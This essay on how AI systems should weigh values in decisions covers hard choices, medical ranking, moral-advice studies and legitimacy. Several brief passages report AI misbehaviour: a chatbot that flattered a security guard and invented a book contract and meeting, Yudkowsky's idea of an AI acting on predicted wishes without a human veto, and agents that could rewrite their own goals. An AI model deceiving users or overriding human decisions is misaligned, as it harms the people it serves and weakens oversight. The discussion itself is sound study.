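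This can happen without anyone cheating, because analysts need some common scale before they can add unlike things together. Dawes warns that weighting incomparable measures without one would be nonsensical. His preferred method, which adjusts each column by its average and its spread, would also rank the sea wall first.

When the scale depends on the worst and best plans, the list of plans affects the ranking too. Suppose the AI adds the option of doing nothing, which scores 10 for safety and 85 for community. Stretching the columns again gives river restoration 75.6, the sea wall 62.4, and relocation and doing nothing 50 each. Adding the option of doing nothing puts river restoration back in first place, even though that option ties for last.

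So "safety and community matter equally" is an incomplete instruction. The council has to say how much of one it would give up for a given gain in the other. Decision analysts often ask about particular changes, such as whether raising safety from 60 to 95 is worth more or less than raising community from 20 to 80. The answer can keep its meaning if the scale changes, as long as someone converts it correctly. Asking about homes and injuries would be better still, because few councillors know what one point of community represents.

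### A ranking with the goal built in

Medical AI raises the same problem for individuals. McDougall's *Computer knows best?* (2019) criticised IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Oncologists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained the system, and it drew on more than 300 medical journals and 200 textbooks. It sorted each patient's treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended), and ranked them by disease-free survival, roughly how long patients live without the cancer coming back.

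McDougall, a bioethicist, objected that the system ranked treatments by one fixed value, living as long as possible, which not every patient puts first. In an invented case, one treatment gives a patient 30 months of life, 10 of them severely ill, and another gives 27 months, 2 of them severely ill. Ranking by length of life favours the first treatment. A patient who counts a month of severe illness as half a good month would score the first at 25 and the second at 26, and so prefer the second.

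McDougall argued that a patient's values should drive Watson's ranking of treatments from the start. A defender could say that those values come in when doctor and patient discuss the list, since doctors using Watson could look up each treatment's side effects. McDougall thought that consulting the patient's values about a finished list gave them a secondary place. She also worried that neither doctor nor patient would notice that a value had produced the order, and that they might think the computer had simply worked out the right answer.

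In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci (2019) replied that McDougall had confused AI in general with machine learning, and had overlooked how machine learning could use large amounts of data to personalise medicine. His most relevant objection was that Watson gave evidence-based advice while people still made the decision, a distinction McDougall had failed to make.

That distinction matters, but the green label still contains a value judgement. "This treatment gives 30 months on average, 10 of them severely ill" is evidence a patient can use whatever she values. "Recommended" depends on how much those 10 months count, just as "evacuate" depends on how harmful a false alarm would be. Personalised predictions would not solve this, since a system could forecast one patient's survival perfectly and still rank her treatments by a goal she does not share.

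McDougall's remedy was "value-flexible" AI, which would rank treatments by each patient's goals. She took encouragement from an urban planning simulation whose designers had refused to favour any group's values and let each group judge the alternatives by its own. Chatbots have since made such a system easier to build, because patients can describe what matters to them in ordinary words, though they still have to know this before they see the options.

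### Learning what an aim costs

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that people often cannot settle their aims before they consider the means, because they find out what they want partly by finding out what it would take to get it. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he illustrated this with Charles Lamb's tale about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, people taste the meat and enjoy it, and from then on they burn down houses whenever they want roast pork. The story is absurd because the villagers treat the meal as worth having no matter what they destroy to get it. Anyone who considered the loss of the houses would look for another way to cook pork or decide to eat something else.

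For Dewey, an aim is provisional, and learning about the means can give people a good reason to change it. Suppose the flood council begins with a weight of 0.9 on safety because the councillors feel that hardly anything else matters. With that weight, relocation ranks first. The councillors then learn how much community they would lose by relocating, in exchange for a little more safety than the wall offers. If they decide that this is too much to give up, the weight they actually place on safety must be below 0.80. They have not been inconsistent, because they didn't know what a weight of 0.9 implied when they chose it.

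The councillors could not have given the AI the correct weight at the start, even if their deeper values never changed. One could argue that they always wanted the residents' lives to go well, and that the estimates only showed them what this required. A more serious worry is that people may also change their weights for bad reasons. Experimenters have tested whether a machine's analysis can shift what people care about without giving them any new reason to care.

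If people learn their values partly from the estimates, it is a mistake to collect the weights once, run the analysis and announce a winner. In 2015 the economist Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the climate panel's working group on cutting emissions, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch proposed an alternative. Drawing on Dewey, they rejected the common arrangement in which politicians fix the goals and experts find the means. In their model, experts map several pathways, each with a goal, the means of reaching it and the likely side effects, and state the value assumptions behind each one. The public can then revise its goals and ask the experts to map more pathways. For example, people who favoured a strict limit on warming might reconsider how to reach it, or the limit itself, if they learned that one pathway would turn a great deal of farmland over to growing fuel.

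In the flood town, an AI working this way would show the range of weights over which each plan comes first, rather than naming a winner at w = 0.5. It would also show how those ranges shift if someone measures community differently, and describe how each plan would look decades later, including what the wall would cost to maintain and whether people would build more houses behind it. Councillors who disagreed about the weight might still agree on the plan, since the wall comes first at both 0.60 and 0.75.

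An AI that lays out the options still has to leave some out when there are many. It could describe three plans in full, but if it found a thousand, it would have to pick a few to represent the rest. To pick them, it would need some measure of how similar the plans are, and two plans that look almost the same to an engineer may look very different to the people whose street only one of them would save.

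## Are there choices that no amount of analysis can settle?

So far, the flood council has hesitated only when it lacked an estimate or hadn't settled how much weight to give something. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some choices stay open even for a person who has all the relevant facts and knows what matters. If she is right, better analysis will never settle these choices, and an AI that always names a best option will sometimes decide a question that the facts and values leave open.

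### Neither better nor equal

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang gives the example of someone choosing between a career in law and one in graphic design. She knows both careers well and judges that neither would be better for her. To test whether they are equally good, Chang improves one slightly and asks whether it is now the better choice. If two bags weigh exactly the same, adding a coin to one makes it heavier. Likewise, if the two careers were exactly equal, an extra £500 a year for lawyers should make law the better choice. But she may well find that it doesn't, in which case the careers were not equally good.

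Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, sets out Chang's reasoning in steps. For the two careers, it goes like this:

1. Neither law nor design is better than the other.
2. Law with the extra £500 is better than law without it.
3. Law with the extra £500 is not better than design.
4. If law and design were equally good, law with the extra £500 would be better than design.
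5. So law and design are not equally good.

Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Chang concludes that besides being better, worse or equal, one option can be on a par with another. Options on a par differ in kind, and each is better in some respects, but overall they are in the same neighbourhood of value. She calls a choice between them a hard choice. The stakes don't determine whether a choice is hard, so choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Ethiopia can be hard while deciding to marry the person you love is easy.

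Any system that gives each option a score will misdescribe options that are on a par. If design scores 70, law has to score higher, lower or the same, but when two careers are on a par, neither is better and they aren't equally good.

### Ignorance, incomparability and vagueness

Chang answers the objection that one career may really be better and the person choosing just doesn't know enough to tell which. In her example, someone has tasted both an apple pie and a lemon sorbet, and all that matters is which tastes better to her. She seems to know everything relevant, yet she may find neither tastier, even with whipped cream on the pie.

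This answer is not conclusive, because people can be unsure how much they enjoy something, just as they can be unsure whether a dim light has become brighter. Still, according to Wang's *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2026), only a minority of philosophers hold that hard choices come solely from ignorance. Wang uses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Even if the student had known exactly what he would add to the war effort and how his mother would fare without him, he might still not have known what to do.

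Another explanation is that law and design can't be compared at all. If so, nobody could have more reason overall to choose one over the other. But Chang points out that people facing hard choices often conclude that they have most reason to take one option. She also distinguishes incomparability from the lack of a common unit. No unit measures both watching television and falling in love, but few people would struggle to say which they value more.

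Villiger (2026) reports in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* that the philosopher John Broome and others think hard choices arise because "better than" is vague. An extra £50,000 a year might make law clearly better, and an extra £500 might not, but no exact sum marks the change. On a common version of this view, when the case is unclear, it is neither true nor false that law is better. The small-improvement argument then fails, because it takes "not clearly better" to mean "not better".

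Chang's reply depends on when it is reasonable to choose arbitrarily. If a council offers grants for "old" houses and nobody can say whether a 60-year-old house counts, the council may draw the line at 50 or 70 years. Chang holds that people may always settle vague cases arbitrarily like this, and may also toss a coin when their options are uncertain or incomparable. In a hard choice, she argues, nothing about how the options compare makes a coin toss appropriate, though a deadline or another outside reason might.

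Wang disagrees about small cases and thinks it is fine to toss a coin between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. If Wang is right, a coin toss may seem wrong for Sartre's student because so much is at stake, not because his options are on a par. That would considerably weaken Chang's case against vagueness.

A council using AI can leave much of this dispute to philosophers. If two flood plans are on a par, or if the word "better" is too vague to rank them, more facts about the river won't determine which is better. If one plan is better and the council doesn't know which, more analysis could help, but only if it revealed how much safety and community really matter. Whether an AI could know that better than people is a separate question.

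### Committing to an option

Chang thinks people can respond to a hard choice by drifting or by committing. Someone who drifts takes one option for the reasons in its favour but doesn't put herself behind it. Someone who commits stands behind some feature of an option, which gives the option weight it did not have before. Cheng reports in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* that Chang explained this in a talk at Oxford in February 2025 with the example of someone choosing between Tom, Dick and Harry, who are on a par as partners. By committing to Harry, she can make him the best partner for her. If she drifts into a relationship with him, he remains on a par with the other two.

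Suppose two graduates choose design. One commits to making things that people use every day, and the other makes no such commitment. A year later, a law firm offers each of them a job with slightly better pay. The one who committed has a reason to refuse, because design has become the better career for her. The other could reasonably accept, since for her the two careers are still on a par.

Dewey thought a council might change its weights when it learned what it would have to give up to achieve its aims. Chang goes further and thinks a council with nothing left to learn could still make community count for more by committing to it. Commitment can do this only when the other reasons leave the options on a par, so it could not justify choosing a plan that was clearly worse.

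It is less obvious how a group commits. Nine councillors might vote for river restoration for nine different reasons, some unrelated to the river. They would have chosen a plan, but people might still not know what the council stands for when the next plan arrives.

Villiger argues that AI can help a person commit. Someone torn between becoming a physician and a philosopher might talk to a chatbot and realise that she wants to be responsible for other people's well-being. She might also find a reason in the chatbot's text that she had not considered, and adopt it as her own. But if she asked the chatbot which career to choose and simply obeyed, Villiger thinks she would not have committed, because she would have no reason of her own.

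### If a machine could predict the commitment

According to Cheng, Chang accepts that machines can predict commitments but holds that a prediction cannot replace one. A commitment changes what a person has reason to do only if she makes it. An AI that knew her well might predict which career she would commit to, but she would still have to make the commitment. Similarly, a friend may know for certain that you would promise to help her move house, but you have no promise to keep until you make one.

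This reply works best for choices that people have to live with for a long time. If an AI correctly predicted that the first graduate would commit to design, and enrolled her, she would have the right career but no commitment to draw on when the law firm called, though she could still commit later. For a holiday, it is harder to see what she would lose by letting the AI book Lisbon.

The prediction would also be hard to learn from past behaviour. Villiger notes that someone who commits to tennis when it is on a par with football will keep choosing tennis, as will someone who always preferred it. A person who drifts may switch between the two, as may someone who is indifferent. An AI that saw only people's choices could not distinguish commitment from preference, or drifting from indifference.

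In *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, the interviewer suggested that AI would go wrong only in hard cases. Chang compared such an AI to well-meaning parents who want their child to become a doctor and marry a particular person. Their choices need not be bad, but a child who followed them all would become the person her parents wanted and would never use her own power to decide.

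### Machines that recognise hard choices

Chang proposes building machines that can report a hard choice between A and B, as well as choose A, choose B or call them equal. After reporting a hard choice, the machine would stop and wait for a person to decide. People would not have to approve every decision, but they would make the ones where their commitment could change what counts as best.

*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes Chang's attempt to build such systems. She leads the project with the roboticist Nick Hawes, and the team includes the logician Kit Fine and Sian Gooding of Google DeepMind. A UK government research grant for AI safety supports the work. In the recruitment version, a program assesses candidates against criteria that people have set and flags any hard choice to the hiring committee. The committee decides what matters most, and its decision also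 changes how the program treats later candidates. The team is also prototyping an app that helps people identify a hard choice in their own lives and find a commitment that would resolve it.

The faculty calls the project a modest one-year initiative using simplified "toy" models, and its description includes no test results. In the 2026 interview, Chang was still saying that developers should undertake the wider redesign of AI, and that it would be expensive. Bryce Goodman's related project for senior American and British military commanders was at an early stage when the faculty described it.

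### Goodman's limit on AI

Goodman had drawn a harsher conclusion from Chang's theory in 2021, that AI cannot resolve hard choices however capable it becomes. Machine learning systems train towards an objective function, a formula that turns everything good and bad about a result into one number. If two options are on a par, no such number describes how they compare. Goodman also criticised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should learn what people value by watching them choose. He argued that in a hard choice people partly create their reasons by choosing.

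Goodman thinks that AI should not resolve such choices either, and uses fairness in hiring as his example. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two districts, and 50 from the first and 20 from the second are suited to the job. An algorithm that recommends exactly the suited people treats them alike wherever they live, but it recommends 50% of one district's applicants and only 20% of the other's. If it recommends 35 from each district, the rates match, but it leaves out at least 15 suited people from the first and includes at least 15 unsuited people from the second. Goodman cites a proof that several common measures of fairness generally conflict like this. He holds that these measures are on a par, so people have to commit to one.

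The conflict proves that someone has to choose a measure, but it doesn't prove that the measures are on a par. One might be better for hiring surgeons, and another for awarding places on a training course.

Goodman also wrote before ChatGPT appeared. Wang points out that an advanced chatbot, asked about a difficult choice, can often say that it is hard and explain what favours each side. Its answers may still not reflect any real openness. Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu (2025), in *Crocodile Tears*, presented AI models with tragic trade-offs. According to Harvard's Ash Center, which published the work, the models appeared to struggle but chose the same option in 87% of those dilemmas. People who are truly undecided choose roughly at random. (That pattern doesn't show that they toss mental coins, since people who committed in different directions would also split roughly evenly.)

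*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that models tended to give a single recommendation even where people persistently disagreed about who should receive an organ. Training on a small number of human decisions made the models express indecision more often, but they did not learn to match people's judgments about when indecision was appropriate.

### Wang's two problems

Wang asks what would happen if AI agents made such choices, and finds two obstacles. The first, the identification problem, is that agents built to optimise several goals cannot recognise a hard choice. Many of them use a weighted sum, like the council's formula, which always yields a winner or a tie. Others list the options on the Pareto front, those that no other option beats on one goal without losing on another. But an easy choice can also leave several options on the front. If a flood wall would save a hundred lives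 but require removing one park bench, doing nothing would still be on the front, because it keeps the bench.

Wang sketches a possible solution in which an agent has several scoring formulas with slightly different but reasonable weights. If the same option scores highest on every formula, the choice is easy. Otherwise, the agent reports a hard choice. The table below shows how this could work for the flood plans at three weights. It leaves out relocation, which loses at all three.

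| Weight on safety | Sea wall | River restoration | River restoration with 1 more point of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 65 | **70** | **70.5** |
| 0.55 | 67.5 | **69** | **69.6** |
| 0.60 | **70** | 68 | 68.6 |

The formulas rank the wall and the river plan differently, and they still do after a small improvement to the river plan, as Chang's test requires. With 10 more points for community, the river plan would win at all three weights and the choice would be easy.

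An agent like this could be useful even if Chang is wrong about parity, because the same disagreement would appear if "better" were vague or if the council were unsure of its weights. But somebody has to choose the range of reasonable weights. If the agent's designers had used 0.60 to 0.70, every formula would have ranked the sea wall first and the council would not have learned that the choice was hard.

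Wang's resolution problem would remain even if agents could identify hard choices perfectly. To resolve a hard choice, in Wang's sense, an agent has to move from having no preference to having one by rethinking its own goals. A coin toss would pick an option but leave the agent with no preference. Some AI systems can adjust their goals within limits, but people design that process to serve human purposes. Wang is unsure whether anyone should remove those limits, since an agent that could rewrite its goals might adopt ones that conflict with ours.

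### Too many hard choices to hand over

Handing each hard choice to a person would avoid the resolution problem, but Wang thinks this often won't work. The agent first has to notice that the choice is hard. Even if it does, asking can be impractical. A self-driving car constantly trades safety against comfort and progress, and stopping to ask the driver each time would be dangerous and defeat the purpose of the car. People have also used ordinary computer programs for decades without expecting them to recognise hard choices, so Wang asks why Chang thinks AI must. He accepts, though, that the problem grows as people supervise AI less closely.

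In the Cherwell interview, Chang argues that the cost does not excuse the mistake. If developers had built machines that could never rate two options as equal, she says, everyone would expect them to fix it, and they should do the same for machines that can't recognise parity. That argument may justify spending a great deal on better software, but it doesn't help the car, which would have no time to consult a person however well it recognised a hard choice. In such cases people would have to make their commitments in advance, or accept that the machine will sometimes pick for them.

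Searching for more options could also produce more hard choices. Among the three original flood plans, the sea wall ranks first at every safety weight from 0.60 to 0.78. If the AI also finds the lower wall with raised houses, the new plan ranks first at 0.60, while the sea wall still ranks first at 0.78. The council has a better set of plans, but by Wang's method an easy choice has become a hard one. An AI that examined hundreds of plans could find many that are nearly tied for first.

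### Choices that change the person choosing

Some choices are difficult because people can't know what an option is like until they have taken it. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls these transformative choices, and her best-known example is becoming a parent. Having a child may also change what people care about, so that someone who loved parties comes to prefer evenings at home.

Villiger says AI can help with an easy choice by finding information faster and making predictions more accurate, and with a hard choice by helping a person commit. But he argues that it cannot make a transformative choice rational, because nobody has the data to predict how much value the new life would hold for this particular person. For someone deciding whether to have a child, other parents' ratings do not solve this, because each parent may use a different scale, just as a temperature of 20 could be in Celsius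 or Fahrenheit. We can convert between those temperature scales because both assign numbers to the freezing and boiling points of water, but Villiger sees no such fixed points for comparing how much different people value their lives.

The council should still learn from other people's experience. If nine in ten families who left another flooded town regretted it, that is a reason for caution. But suppose most residents oppose relocation now and most would be glad of it ten years later. Even if an AI predicted both correctly, the council would still have to decide whether to go by what residents want today or by what they would want after the move had changed them.

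In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) worries that AI may hide this kind of openness. Ji borrows the word "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for big, often irreversible decisions that people make knowing they are giving up another life. She contrasted it with drifting into a future through inertia, and with converting, in which someone coerces a person into new values. In Ji's "illusion of opting", people seem to make a meaningful choice, but an AI has already shaped which futures look realistic or desirable, and they become less able to question those futures.

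Ji's most extreme case is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months a chatbot praised his work, claimed to have negotiated a 100,000-yuan advance for a book, and told him where to meet an agent. The chatbot had made up the contract and the meeting. He later printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to demand an explanation.

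That case involves plain falsehood, but Ji thinks accurate predictions can also mislead people by making an open future look settled. For example, a student might choose computer science because an AI ranks it highly, while AI is changing the jobs the degree was supposed to lead to. Ji argues from philosophy and individual cases, so we don't know how common the illusion is. One remedy Ji proposes is "existential honesty", which means admitting what prediction cannot tell people. If an AI predicted that most residents of the flood town would be glad they had moved, it would also have to make clear that the move would have changed them by then.

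## Why should people set the values if AI might judge them better?

If moral questions have right answers and AI becomes better than people at finding them, letting people set the values will make some decisions worse. People might still have good reasons to keep setting them. Nobody has a reliable way to check whether a machine's moral judgement is better than ours, and better judgement doesn't by itself give anyone the right to decide for others. Neither reason justifies ignoring good moral advice from a machine.

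The case for letting AI set the values is the same as the case for letting it make the forecasts. A council can misjudge what matters just as it can misjudge the river. Suppose the right weight on safety is 0.7, so the sea wall scores 75 and river restoration 66. A council that set the weight at 0.5 would choose river restoration, which is 9 points worse for the town. Residents would be as badly off as if a wrong forecast had led to that choice.

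People make such mistakes out of ignorance, confusion and bias, according to Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, add that people react more strongly to rare disasters than to steady losses. In the 1990s, outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria did not, although they made more people ill and killed more. An AI that avoided these errors could judge better than many councils, even without any special moral insight.

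### An adviser that starts from your values

Giubilini and Savulescu propose software that would correct people by their own standards. The user states her principles or answers questions so the software can infer them. The software then gathers the relevant facts and ranks her options by how well they fit her principles. Someone who cares about animals could ask for a nearby restaurant that buys no meat from intensive farms, which she would struggle to find by herself.

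This artificial moral advisor is based on the "ideal observer" of the philosopher Roderick Firth. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them at once, and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. On his theory, a moral statement is roughly a claim about how such an observer would react. The advisor is less ambitious because it only advises people on what they ought to do given their own principles. For example, if a council claims to value every resident's safety equally, the advisor might show that the council's plan protects only the richer side of the river.

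That lets people set most of the values, but not all of them. Moral experts would build in filters so that the advisor never recommended killing or stealing, even in the rare cases where stealing might save someone from starvation. Giubilini and Savulescu also hope that the advisor would move its users towards more objective moral codes, and perhaps even persuade them to adopt such codes. If it did persuade them, it would be starting to set the values itself.

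Giubilini and Savulescu's own example shows why someone might want AI to judge her values. A user adopts utilitarianism, the view that she should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, and the software recommends that she give away half her income. She might give a third instead, or decide that she isn't a utilitarian. Giubilini and Savulescu welcome this, because she is adjusting her principles and her judgements until they fit together. But she can't easily tell whether she has corrected a bad principle or made an excuse for keeping her money, and a machine with better moral judgement than hers could judge which she had done.

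### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI safety, wanted a very powerful AI to act on what people would want if they knew more, instead of what they ask for. In his example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would satisfy his request without helping him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

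Yudkowsky extends this idea to cases where people lack wisdom as well as facts. The AI would work out what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people they hope to be, and had matured together. It would act where those wishes agreed. A strong and settled preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%, so this would not be a majority vote.

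Some of these wishes are much further than others from what people think now, and Yudkowsky measures the distance by how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person concerned. Fred would agree about box B at once. Similarly, if the councillors had chosen river restoration because they wrongly believed that a dam upstream was sound, the AI could tell them it wasn't and they would change their vote. But if the AI concluded that after centuries of reflection they would want to abandon the valley, for reasons no living councillor could follow, they would have to take that conclusion on trust.

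Yudkowsky thinks that if Fred hears a friend's argument and still refuses, the friend should accept his refusal, because people are bad at guessing what others would want on reflection and too fond of interfering in their lives. He does not hold a superintelligent AI to the same rule. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or stop it, but he worried that this would give people from the past a veto over the future. He suggests that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000. The judge may not know whether the AI is mistaken or wise, so she could end up stopping a wise one.

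Yudkowsky argued that humanity would remain in charge of its own destiny because the AI would take its aims from people. But the AI would act on predictions of what people want, so a council would never need to meet to decide. If Chang is right about hard choices, there may also be no correct prediction to make until the council commits to an option. Yudkowsky partly allowed for this, and wanted the AI to leave options open where humanity's future decisions were still unpredictable.

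### When people prefer the machine's advice

Both proposals assume abilities that AI may not have. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people compare moral advice from AI and humans.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 299 American adults pairs of moral evaluations without revealing that GPT-4 had written one of each pair. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations as better. But university students had written the human evaluations, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to style.

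*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with a stronger opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about as nuanced.

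In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) repeated the contest with GPT-4. They used only columns published after the model's release and showed it one of Appiah's replies so that the styles would match. People who did not know which advice came from the AI chose it 57% of the time. Most of that preference came from the general public. MBA students split almost evenly, and the eleven academics and clergy chose the AI's advice 55.5% of the time, which could easily be chance.

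In a second experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues found that 72.6% of those who had seen no advice would rather consult a human than an AI. Among others who read advice from both, 53.2% favoured the human's when the sources were labelled and 46.3% when they weren't. Reading the advice may have given people a better opinion of the AI's. But the first group was asked whom they would want advice from, while the others were asked which advice was more useful, and this difference may explain part of the drop.

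These studies measure what readers think of advice, and advice that seems useful or trustworthy can still be wrong. Readers may prefer answers that agree with what they already believe. If an AI were far ahead of its raters morally, it might score badly, as an abolitionist advice columnist probably would have in a slaveholding town. Ratings also depend on things unrelated to who is right. In *A moral Turing test*, people agreed more with a justification when they believed a human had written it, whether or not one had. Newer models may well earn higher ratings, but that wouldn't show that their advice is right.

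### Where the right answer would come from

Whether AI could judge values better than people depends partly on what makes a value judgement right. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are correct, there may be a right weight to give safety, or at least a right range, and AI could come closer to it than any person. But it might not, because it would have learned about morality largely from what people have written, including their mistakes.

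Subjectivists think values depend on the attitudes of the person who holds them. Constructivists think moral truths are whatever people would accept if they reasoned suitably. John Rawls, for example, asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know whether they would be rich or poor in it. On either view, there are no values without people to hold them, so it might seem guaranteed that people will ultimately decide what the values are.

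People can be wrong about their own values, so an AI might judge those values better than they do. A resident may insist that only safety matters to her, although she has twice turned down a safer house to stay near her sister. An AI that knew her history might predict better than she could what she would say after a month's thought. A constructivist could likewise ask an AI to work out what the people in Rawls's thought experiment would agree to.

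Older models did not do this well. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two ChatGPT models' predictions with the average ratings 940 people gave to 60 situations. The predictions rose and fell with the real ratings but missed them by a clear margin in 52 cases. The size of these errors matters for setting weights. An AI could know that residents value safety more than community and still be unable to choose between the sea wall and river restoration, because the choice depends on how much more they value safety.

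People in a town also disagree about values. An early program called MedEthEx learned from a medical ethicist who rated possible responses to each case on four moral duties and then gave her verdict. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that the program could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. A modern system could accept thousands of conflicting judgements, but somebody would have to make another value judgement about how to combine them.

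Some constructivists would also object that the right plan is the one residents actually accept after arguing it out, not the one they *would* accept. On that view, an AI can predict the result but can't replace the argument, just as an accurate exit poll doesn't elect anyone. So a subjectivist might let a machine set the values, while a realist might refuse because she doubts anyone could tell whether the machine had found the truth.

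### How could anyone check?

People can check a forecast against what happens, but they can't use a flood to check whether safety deserved a weight of 0.7. They could test whether the AI agrees with them, but an AI that always agreed could not improve on their judgement. They could test whether its values are consistent, but a fanatic's values can be consistent too. They could also let it argue its case and see whether it convinces them, but a persuasive AI might convince them of something false.

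A better test might be to train a model only on texts written before 1800 and see whether it produces moral conclusions that were rare then and are common now. Success would be impressive, but it would only show that the model had predicted our views, which could still be wrong.

When two AI models disagree about a moral question, it is hard to tell which one judges better. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* put two dilemmas 1,000 times each to GPT-4o and to o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at greater length. In one, you can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. GPT-4o advised doing so 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%. In the other, you can save the five only by pushing a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. GPT-4o never advised it, and o1-mini did so 40.1% of the time. A utilitarian could see o1-mini's answers as moral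 progress, while someone who thinks it wrong to use a man to stop the trolley would see them as a moral decline, and o1-mini's scores in mathematics couldn't prove either of them right.

Yudkowsky's own safety rule was to trust nothing, moral principles included, until you have seen it work better than you do. People can apply that rule to some corrections, but not to wishes they would find incomprehensible. For example, if the AI shows the councillors that they gave less weight to a street because its residents are poor, they may recognise the bias immediately.

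This doubt doesn't prove that people judge better, since nobody has verified the council's moral judgement either, but it is a reason to avoid arrangements that nobody can reverse. Residents can replace a council whose values turn out badly. As with forecasts, a mistake would also spread further if many towns relied on the same AI.

### Being right and being in charge

Even if someone solved the checking problem, David Estlund's argument in *Democratic Authority* (2008) would still apply. Estlund grants that political questions can have right answers and that some people know them better than others, but he denies that this knowledge gives them authority over everyone else. For example, a neighbour who knows exactly what you ought to eat has no right to order you to eat it.

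His reason is that power over people needs a justification that everyone with a reasonable point of view could accept, and people can reasonably dispute any list of moral experts. Well-educated voters, for instance, might share a bias that nobody has identified. Residents could dispute an AI's credentials on similar grounds, since a company chose how to train it and may profit from the AI's recommendations.

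This argument is weaker than it first appears, because Estlund thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to decide better than chance. Fairness alone wouldn't be enough, since a coin toss is also fair. If every reasonable person could accept an AI as judge, and it decided better than voters do, his theory would seem to favour the AI.

People might also choose to let an AI set the values. *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (Tasioulas, 2022) mentions a poll in which 51% of Europeans favoured replacing at least some of their members of parliament with AI. If a town voted to adopt an AI's weights and could later vote to drop them, the authority would still come from the residents. Estlund's argument is an objection to an AI, or the company that owns it, taking charge on the grounds that it knows best.

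John Danaher's "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016) adapts the argument to algocracy, or rule by algorithm. Danaher argues that a public decision needs more than good results to be legitimate. The people who live under it must also be able to take part in making it and to understand the reasons for it. If officials rely on systems whose reasoning nobody can follow, their decisions may improve but lose legitimacy.

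People already live under many rules they don't understand, such as building codes based on engineering that few of them could check. Engineers have a record of bridges that stayed up, and a flood model can have a record too, but there is no such record for how much weight a value should get. If an AI gives a resident's ties to her neighbours very little weight compared with her safety, she can judge that decision only by its reasons. Chatbots can now give reasons in plain language, which answers part of Danaher's worry, provided those reasons actually produced the decision, which is sometimes untrue of the reasons human officials give too.

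Tasioulas thinks even a good explanation may not be enough. He suggests that accuracy may be nearly all that matters in cancer diagnosis, but a robot judge would sacrifice the reciprocity between fellow citizens that he considers central to the rule of law, even if its sentences were less biased than a human judge's. It doesn't share in human solidarity and can't answer for what it does as a human judge can.

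A defendant might gladly give up that reciprocity for a fairer sentence. If AI judges reduced unjust sentences from 10 in 100 to 9, keeping human judges might be worth one more unjust sentence in every 100. If AI judges reduced them to 1, anyone who wanted to keep human judges would have to explain why nine people in every 100 should spend longer in prison so that a human can sentence them.

### Taking moral answers on trust

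Most of us take a forecaster's word about rain, but many people are uneasy when someone thinks eating meat is wrong only because a friend told her so, even if the friend is right. The philosopher Sarah McGrath has argued that this unease is a puzzle for moral realists, who believe that there are moral facts, because we accept other kinds of fact from experts. Part of the explanation may be that we can't check who the moral experts are.

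Alison Hills has another answer, and *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) applies it to AI. We can learn from someone else that an act is wrong, but we have to work out for ourselves why, and that understanding lets us handle new cases. A council that accepted 0.7 on an AI's authority could choose a flood plan. But if it had to decide the next year whether to build a school on the flood plain, the number would be little help in working out how to treat children who had no say in the risk.

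Landes and colleagues distinguish deferring to a source from taking inspiration from it. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, or he can point to the window and let her see for herself. An AI could likewise ask the councillors whether the relocation plan treats tenants worse than homeowners. This can work even if the AI understands nothing, because the councillors do the judging. Similarly, participants in the military field study *Robots in the moral loop* who agreed with a robot adviser gave their own reasons, and often said that they didn't trust its moral reasoning.

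Landes and colleagues also fear that people who defer to AI will lose moral skills through lack of practice. In *How AI Threatens Human Freedom*, Green argues that there is a danger even when people still choose their own goals. If they can no longer achieve anything without AI, they become dependent on it, and it can then begin to shape what they want. Experiments are needed to find out how much AI advice actually changes its users.

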